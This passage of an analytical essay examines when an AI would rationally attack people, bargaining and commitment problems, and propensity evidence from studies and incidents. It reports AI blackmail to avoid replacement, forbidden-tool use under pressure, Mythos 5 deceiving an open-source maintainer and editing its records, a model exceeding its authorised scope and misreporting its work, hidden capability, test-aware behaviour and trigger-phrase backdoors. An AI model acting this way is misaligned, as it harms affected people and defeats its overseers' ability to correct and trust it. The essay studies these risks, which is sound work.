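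If the attack can fail, these figures determine the minimum chance of success at which attacking pays. Suppose γ is 0.99, C is zero and a failed attack ends in shutdown. The minimum is then the value of cooperating divided by the value of a successful attack, which is 99.

| Chance of shutdown per period if the AI cooperates | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

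Frequent shutdowns can thus make a patient AI much more willing to attack. But this model assumes that shutdowns happen to a cooperative AI at random. A credible threat to shut down an AI only if it misbehaves would not reduce the value of cooperation, and it would make an attack less likely to succeed. Developers who want to deter attacks therefore have a reason to be predictable about when they will shut an AI down.

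Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If the AI loses nothing by attacking, people who know this will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace exists. If it would lose by attacking, both sides can safely leave each other alone. This analysis assumes that each side knows the other's incentives and that people can only trust the AI or shut it down, not pay it, bargain with it or restrict what it can do.

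Saklakov's model doesn't support the paper's general conclusion that a capable and patient AI will confront people by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. An attack leaves the AI worse off in four of the six examples in the paper's table, even though none of those AIs has any moral objection to attacking. Aligned AIs stay peaceful in the model because it assigns them an enormous penalty for attacking, so that result illustrates what alignment would achieve but not how to achieve it.

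### Bargaining instead of fighting

The threshold formula treats the value of cooperation as fixed, but people can improve their offer when an AI becomes more dangerous. An AI that can earn money, win arguments and influence laws may also get most of what it wants without the risks of an attack. The formula's c should therefore be the value of the AI's best peaceful option, which may be much higher than the value of its present position.

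Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this problem. Two sides divide a stock of resources, and if they fight, the winner takes everything that survives. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the stock, each expects to get 40 per cent of the original stock (0.5 × 0.8) by fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that.

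If the AI holds only 10 per cent, it expects to gain from attacking when its chance of winning exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. Suppose its actual chance is 50 per cent. People could then offer it 45 per cent and keep 55, which would leave both sides better off than fighting. An AI whose chance of winning exceeds its threshold may therefore demand a better deal instead of attacking.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever fight when fighting is wasteful. He gives two main answers. States may gain by misrepresenting private information about their strength and determination, and they may be unable to commit to a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between AIs and people.

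#### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while people think its chance is only 20 per cent. If war would again destroy 20 per cent of the resources, the AI will demand at least 56 per cent of them and people at least 64 per cent. No division can satisfy both, but if they agreed on the odds, they could avoid a war that both would regret.

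Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between AIs and people to learn from. AIs may also reason about the evidence differently. People may be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools and so see nothing to negotiate.

AIs may also hide their capability. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers what happens if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs aren't too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their capability, including the well-meaning ones that value continuing to run. Tests would then fail to show which AIs were highly capable, and finding that an AI had hidden its capability wouldn't show that it was hostile. Mohseni advises against deciding whether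 to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

#### Promises that may not last

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about their relative strength, if that strength is about to change. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance next year. A war destroys 20 per cent of resources, and the winner of a war this year keeps the rest in both years. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources each year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI can demand at least 0.72 next year, which leaves them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gives them everything this year, their total is at most 1.28, which is less than they can expect from fighting now.

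People would therefore do better to attack first. The AI could promise to ask for less next year, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. If its chance of winning rose only from 20 to 80 per cent, peace could be worth up to 1.36 to people, compared with 1.28 for war, so a deal would be possible. The size and speed of the change matter. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several of the commitment problems that Fearon described.

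Goldstein expects such shifts because AI capabilities can jump suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and because AIs may help improve themselves. Some of what the two sides would most want to bargain over would also change their relative power. Agreeing to keep an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and agreeing to let the AI improve itself would weaken people in the same way. Fearon described a similar difficulty over the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a military advantage to whichever side held it.

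This affects Forethought's proposal too. An AI may doubt that people will pay it once they no longer need its help, and people may doubt that it will keep a deal once it is strong enough to take more. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in capability and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions. Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still halt their development.

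Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to humanity's. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can do almost nothing to hurt them. An AI with an overwhelming advantage would have little reason to offer a deal unless it cared about people or about keeping the peace.

### Peace on worse terms

An AI that never attacks could still leave people badly off. Mohseni examines the hope that people and AIs will need each other and so keep benefiting each other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI could outbid people for land and energy after talks failed, people might accept a deal that left them with less than they had before AI existed.

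In Mohseni's model, the two sides again divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence is the share of its full output that it could produce without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the share that depends on them. Suppose AI has made resources so much more productive that people need only 10 per cent of them to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI's independence is 70 per cent, it would give up as much as 30 per cent, so a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. Once its independence reaches 90 per cent, no such deal is possible.

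Greater capability doesn't change this result if independence stays the same, because what the AI can produce with people and what it can produce without them grow in the same proportion. People may also have leverage if they can damage the AI's output. But if the damage they can do stays constant while output grows, it becomes a shrinking share of the total.

After that, people's position depends on whether the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this by the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal. For a fully independent AI, the weight must be at least

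κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, x is the share people need, and 0.63 is the value the model gives to human welfare before AI. If x is 10 per cent, the minimum weight is 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.994 when κ is 1,000. The figures depend on the units, but the weight approaches 1 in any units if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. If its goals can be satisfied, the required weight stays well short of 1.

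The model assumes that AIs will depend less on people as they become more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that this may be wrong, since new tasks for people might keep appearing. An AI that could get what it wanted without taking anything people have would leave them no worse off. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if an AI no longer depends on people but still wants what they have.

Competition between AIs could erode their concern for people as well. Suppose that aligned AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, that misaligned ones keep everything, and that AIs with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take away 40 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 20 per cent. This exceeds the 10 per cent that misaligned AIs gain by leaving nothing to people, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same population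 of AIs, fewer of them are reliable as misaligned AIs spread. With these figures, misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than half the population.

### Whether an AI would calculate like this

The threshold formula assumes that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility. The usual argument is that others could exploit any AI that didn't. If an AI would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple, it would end up with an apple again, having lost three pennies. Developers want competent systems, so they will probably build ones that avoid such losses.

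In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) finds gaps at each step. Expected utility theory rests on four conditions, and nobody has shown that breaking one of them, continuity, leads to a guaranteed loss. Continuity implies that an AI which prefers a takeover to cooperation, and cooperation to shutdown, would accept some small enough risk of shutdown for a chance to take over. An AI that broke this condition might refuse every gamble with any chance of shutdown. Even if it had no scruples, it would then attack only if it were certain to succeed.

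Avoiding every possible exploitation may also take more effort than it is worth. Company boards that decide by majority vote can end up with circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Calculating the best choice in every situation can take an impossible amount of computing power, so real systems have to approximate. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AIs towards maximising expected utility, but probably not all the way.

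The threshold is often useful even when an agent follows it only approximately. A shopkeeper who has never calculated a probability will still take fewer risks when there is more to lose. The threshold is less useful when an AI doesn't recognise its act as hostile. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its targets were simulated, so better terms for cooperating with people might not have changed its decision.

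Bales also objects that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if an observer is free to choose the utilities. If an AI attacks at poor odds, the observer can say it valued success enormously, and if it stays peaceful at excellent odds, that it disliked the act. Such explanations are made up afterwards and predict nothing, so to use the formula in advance, developers need independent evidence of what an AI values and how strongly. The three AIs in the first example had the same information and the same offer, and differed only in whether 1 per cent of the resources was worth 0.01, 0.1 or 0.63 to them, a value that no general theory of rational choice can determine.

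## Tests of what models are inclined to do

Developers can't directly observe such values in a model, so researchers put it in situations where a harmful act would help it and count how often it commits the act. In these propensity tests, the researchers give the model the means to do harm, usually a simulated tool that would do all the dangerous work at a single command, and observe whether it uses them. In a capability test, by contrast, the model has to write the exploit or plan the synthesis itself, so it is reassuring if the model fails.

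A model that can't yet design a chemical weapon may still be inclined to use a tool that can, and its developers would want to know this before a later version gains the skill. But a propensity is always how often a model does something in a given situation. In OpenAI's preliminary comparison, one model's propensity to attack outside systems differed more than a hundredfold between two setups.

### A safe tool that never works

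Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested 12 models on 979 workplace scenarios. The scenarios cover computer security, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI's copying itself, acquiring resources and dominating other agents. A run goes as follows:

1. The model receives a job, a task and two tools that can each complete the task. One is safe. The other is dangerous, and the instructions forbid it and describe the harm it would do.
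2. The model gathers the details that the safe tool needs and calls it. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind it, so the model has nothing to correct.
3. When the model gives up or has used 12 turns, a message arrives pressing it to finish. Up to 12 such messages follow, each more insistent than the last. The early ones are automated notices, and the last come from senior executives or board members.
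4. The run ends when the model uses the dangerous tool or has held out through every message.

The tools are simulated, so nothing real happens. Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks, and scored the models like this:

Propensity score = runs in which the model used the dangerous tool ÷ all runs

Each model's overall score is the average of its scores in the four fields. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 6.7 per cent in biology, 11.7 in chemistry, 14.7 in computer security and 8.8 in self-proliferation, for an average of 10.5 per cent. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

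| Model | Before any pressure | After all pressure | After all pressure, dangerous tool given a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
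| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe before the pressure starts, so a test without pressure would have shown no difference between them. By the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash has used the dangerous tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

For the last column, the researchers changed only the dangerous tool's name. They replaced a name about forcing "privilege escalation" to read some logs with one about enabling "direct log access". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it and described the consequences. Yet o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled, so much of its caution seems to have been a reaction to alarming words. The models could tell that the tool was forbidden, since they answered no in more than 99 per cent of cases when the researchers asked whether they could use it.

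Models' propensity scores were almost uncorrelated with their general capability, as measured by ratings on a popular leaderboard (correlation about 0.10). With only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6, so this is weak evidence that propensity and capability are unrelated.

The rise from the first column to the second is also hard to interpret, because a model under pressure has more chances to fail. If a model ignored the messages and had a 5 per cent chance of using the dangerous tool at each of the 13 levels, including the one before any pressure, its score would still climb from 5 to 49 per cent, close to GPT-4o's result. But GPT-4o's failures were unevenly spread. About 22 per cent of them came after the first message, compared with 8.5 per cent before it, so something about that message mattered. A control with neutral reminders would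 show whether it was the pressure or simply the prompt to try again.

### What kind of pressure worked

Sehwag and colleagues found that threats to switch the models off and offers of authority did not work best. They should have if a wish to survive or gain power were driving the models.

| Pressure | Average of all 12 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is losing money | 49.0% | 52.6% | 10.8% |
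| Few people are checking the model's actions | 48.2% | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Computing power and other resources are running out | 48.2% | 49.4% | 17.3% |
| The deadline is close | 46.4% | 44.4% | 15.9% |
| The model may lose functions or be replaced | 45.3% | 35.7% | 9.7% |
| The model will gain influence and authority | 42.8% | 40.9% | 7.2% |

The two kinds of pressure that appealed to the model's own interests had the lowest averages. The differences are small, partly because each average includes runs that failed before any message arrived. But the pattern fits a model that is trying to finish its task and finds the permitted route blocked. The models' stated reasons also fit, as the most common was that the dangerous tool was a necessary step towards the objective.

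That is the third of the four routes to harm, an assigned task. The design makes this route the most likely to appear, because every scenario supplies a task and blocks the safe way of doing it. A model that had power as a goal in itself might have little use for log files. The test also covers only a single decision, while a real attack can take hundreds of steps, and at each step a model might stop or, like Mythos 5, justify continuing.

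### Removing the threat and the conflict

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, also from 2025, more directly varied the model's reasons for acting. The researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. The emails showed that an executive was about to have the model replaced and was having an affair. The model could try to stop the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair. When the model's goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

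The researchers then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. So the models weren't blackmailing people simply because they had the chance. Either the threat or the conflict could be enough by itself, though. Some models still used blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal as they did, and in a companion scenario some leaked confidential documents over a conflict of goals without any threat of replacement.

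Leaking documents to serve an assigned goal is ordinary instrumental reasoning. Blackmail to prevent replacement by a model with the same goal is harder to explain, because the replacement would do the same job. The models may place some value on their own continuation, or they may have been completing a familiar kind of story, in which a machine that is about to be switched off finds a compromising letter and uses it for blackmail.

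### Lessons from ape language

The second explanation is close to the one Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) favour in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compare research on AI "scheming" (pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and reported their best moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs.

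Some of the best-known evidence for scheming is just as anecdotal. GPT-4 reportedly hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind to get the worker's help. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. One such anecdote can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs.

Another criticism is that these studies lack controls. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did, which shows that models follow instructions. In other studies, the model receives two incompatible instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and sometimes follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with desserts, by telling a model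 to recommend one but also telling it that another is better. If the model went back and forth between them, no one would take that as evidence that it threatens humanity.

Critics also caution that a model may be playing a role in these tests, and that the words used to describe its behavior can be loaded. According to the blackmail study's own published supplement, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A model that plays a harmful role in a test will not necessarily cause harm outside it. Words such as "pretending" or "willing" also suggest a stable character with beliefs of its own, which a system that can play almost any part may not have.

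The complaint about controls has little force against the blackmail study as a whole, because removing the threat and the conflict is the sort of comparison Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The complaint about role-play does apply, and it limits what anyone can infer about how often a model would blackmail people in an ordinary office. A scenario built to make blackmail tempting could not have measured that rate anyway.

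However, I find the actor comparison less reassuring than it sounds, because an actor uses props, while an AI agent playing a villain may have a working email account. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, but 15 real systems ran the harmful software it published. The effect on those systems was the same whether or not the model was "really" hostile, though the answer matters for predicting what it will do next and deciding how to retrain it.

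Summerfield and colleagues also respond to the claim that propensity doesn't matter because a model capable of scheming is already a significant risk. They agree that capability creates some risk without propensity, but consider it a risk "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They are right about harm the model would start by itself, but people can still misuse a compliant model.

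PropensityBench, which appeared a few months later, addresses some of these criticisms. It reports rates from thousands of tasks instead of anecdotes, repeats the tasks three times, and compares each model's behavior with and without pressure. Fifty-four reviewers with relevant degrees checked whether the scenarios were realistic, and the researchers removed scenarios the reviewers found incoherent. But the models are still role-playing in a fictional workplace, and the permanently broken safe tool is open to the same objection as the blackmail scenario's lack of alternatives.

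### An accidental test on the open internet

In July 2026 the UK institute came across much less artificial evidence during one of its own capability tests, in which agents had to solve a computer-security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most the models could do. On 28 July a security alarm went off because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

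In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

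Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into fraud, so the role-play objection is much weaker here. AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the challenge and that deception was a by-product. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, which partly explains the behaviour. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions for solving the challenge properly. No one had told them to stay off the internet or not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed to be told.

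The table does not directly measure the models' propensities. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, but most of the out-of-bounds actions belonged to a single line of activity, and agents that found another agent's accounts were not acting independently of that agent. The zero for the other five models is also ambiguous. They may have been less inclined to deceive, or they may have lacked the skill to run several false identities at once. PropensityBench avoids this ambiguity by giving every model the same tool.

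AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. An incident is only anecdotal evidence until someone repeats it with the details changed. Anthropic did that with its re-runs of the Mythos 5 incident, and released the original transcript so that others could check the analysis. Of all the work on these incidents, the re-runs come closest to what Summerfield and colleagues recommend, because they started from something the model had done and tested explanations for it. More incidents may be available to test this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

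### When the model recognises the test

If models behave better when they suspect a test, propensity tests will underestimate how often they misbehave. In one version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being evaluated.

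The rates measured in these tests can also be too high, because a model may do things to a company it believes is fictional that it wouldn't do to a real one. So even when researchers know that a model has recognised a test, they don't know whether to adjust the result up or down. AISI still can't say when its agents thought they were in a test, and describes the evidence as mixed.

One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an attempt to do this when testing whether four models would sabotage AI safety research if they had the chance. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute found no sabotage, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do safety research that they considered inappropriate.

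The institute then checked how convincing its tests were. It showed the four models records of routine coding tasks, some from real work by its own staff and some from the test software, and asked which were which. They did little better than chance. On the sabotage tests themselves, however, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could distinguish the tests from real work when asked. The software looked realistic, but the unusual opportunity to do harm revealed that it was a test. This is hard to fix because a propensity test has to include such an opportunity.

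A model that can sort transcripts when asked may not suspect a test while working. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones but not whether its own computer is indoors. Still, the finding makes the clean result less reassuring, as does the rarity of the behaviour that matters most. If a model sabotages one task in a thousand, a test with 300 tasks has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no sabotage, even if the model doesn't suspect a test.

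### Changing the inclination but not the ability

The best evidence that capability and propensity are separate comes from experiments that change one and leave the other nearly unchanged. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

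The training did not teach GPT-4o a new way to harm people, since it could already write insecure code on request. A control experiment suggests that the training changed the kind of assistant the model had learned to be. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same flawed code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Summerfield and colleagues single out this study for how carefully it tested when the behaviour appears.

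Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they contained that phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would have judged the model safe.

Fine-tuning comes late in a model's development. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went back to the beginning, when a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. That text includes a good deal of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or rebel. To find out whether models learn to behave as such writing expects them to, Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion word fragments. The versions differed in what they read about AI:

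- one read ordinary web text
- one read the same text with most discussion of AI removed
- one read the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the total
- one read the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs that face a temptation and behave well.

The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers had written the extra documents to match the 2,671 questions that came from articles. They held out the remaining questions, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

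| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent may reflect hardly any preference rather than a bad character. The increase also disappeared on the textbook questions. Stronger evidence of harm is that removing discussion of AI lowered the figures, though much less than adding good examples did.

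All four versions then went through the same further training in conversation and safety. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, and the version trained with good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may correct a fault more easily when the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

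Capability changed much less. Across seven standard tests, the average score was 49 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text and 45 per cent for the one with good examples throughout. Scores for following instructions stayed the same, but scores on easy science questions fell from 85 to 74 per cent. When the researchers added the good examples only near the end of the initial training, the average fell by two points and most of the benefit remained.

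This study has the strongest controls of the group, because the researchers knew what each model had read and changed little else. But it is among the weakest measures of behaviour, since the models only picked an answer to a short question and had no tools. PropensityBench shows that a model's stated view of a rule can differ widely from what it does when a task is going badly. The researchers also trained each version of the model only once, because a single run takes about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip.

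Tice and colleagues also found that a good start did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. A company could therefore take a model that had passed every propensity test, fine-tune it on careless code and end up with one that would fail them. The model's ability to write exploits would probably change little.

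## Whether safety rules should respond to capability alone

The careless fine-tuning would not change how a rule based only on the ability to write exploits applied to that model. It would matter under a rule based on propensity tests, but only if someone repeated the tests. Current safety rules use both kinds of evidence, though capability usually determines when they begin to apply.

### What the current rules measure

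Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use one | Filter conversations, exempt trusted users, keep testing for ways round the filters, and secure the model |
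| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | With the model, a well-funded team no longer needs one of the world's few leading specialists | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish its capabilities and propensities, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
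| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically and get outside review |

The two weapons thresholds don't depend on what the model is inclined to do. Anthropic treats restrictions on the model's behaviour as protections, so a model that could help design a weapon but always refused would still have crossed the threshold. The third threshold also considers opportunity, meaning how much people rely on the model and its access to sensitive systems. It covers sabotage that a model could commit "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so a model can reach it without any sign of a hostile motive. Evidence about motive matters afterwards, when the developer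 has to argue that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the fourth threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The definition allows this because it includes a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

Reaching a threshold does not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor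 is close behind, or strong evidence that all its competitors have protections it can't yet match.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a similar structure. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and its 2025 versions apply them even to misalignment. These levels depend on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. If it can, the framework suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an initial remedy.

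The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists model capabilities, model propensities and model affordances as separate sources of systemic risk. Affordances include the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and how the developer releases the model, so they largely correspond to opportunity. But whether a model gets this scrutiny still depends on its capability. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

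### Two decisions in autumn 2026

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in those fields must apply for access. Before the release, Anthropic had to judge whether the underlying model had crossed the CB-2 threshold.

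*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Anthropic had 32 participants work with the model, half on a task about bacteriophages and half on one about rare earths. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work, and it cited research that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

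Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic had become less certain over the year. In June, it called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it held the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that the assessment depended on tests requiring a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. New models were arriving every two or three months, which left little time for slow tests.

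OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety.

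Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other how it reported what it had done. Both measure propensity, so tests for dangerous capabilities alone would not have revealed either fault.

Capability still mattered to the decision. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a nuisance when a person checks every step, but much more dangerous when people leave it to work alone for hours, as OpenAI expected them to do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

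The two kinds of problem also need different remedies. Anthropic can reduce the danger from a model's knowledge of biology by limiting who can use the model and for what purposes. Vetting customers would have done little to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its instructions, because a model can overstep them even when its customer is honest. OpenAI could instead have restricted the model's permissions or trained it further.

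### Reasons to act on capability

Capability is usually easier to demonstrate than motive. Developers know a model can write a working exploit once it has written one. But if the model declines to use an exploit in a hundred tests, they still don't know what it would do in a real network, particularly if it recognised the tests. They have to estimate intent, as governments do in Singer's formula, and may discover a mistake only after an attack.

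A finding about a model's motives can be accurate and later go out of date, because a customer with permission to fine-tune the model could accidentally repeat Betley and colleagues' experiment. Such a small amount of fine-tuning rarely removes a dangerous skill.

Anyone who steals a model gets its capability, can supply a motive, and can remove its tendency to refuse. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers who reach the weapons thresholds show that attackers could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing the model. At the CB-2 threshold, the argument must also cover models that a thief has modified. At the automated-research threshold, it must cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Testing the model's own inclinations cannot address these concerns, because they are about what other people would do with it.

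Summerfield and colleagues warn against a related argument, that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming AI because scheming could be catastrophic. They say the stakes should not affect how anyone assesses the evidence, because letting them do so invites groupthink and damages the field's credibility. This principle is sound for estimating probabilities, but it doesn't require waiting for strong evidence before taking precautions. A developer can take a precaution against a very large loss while openly saying that the harm will probably never happen.

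### The inability argument

If a system is unable to do a particular harm, its developers don't need to prove that it has good intentions. This is the *inability argument*, and it follows from the product of motive, capability and opportunity. None of the three probabilities can exceed 1, so

Chance of harm ≤ chance that the model is capable of it, given a motive

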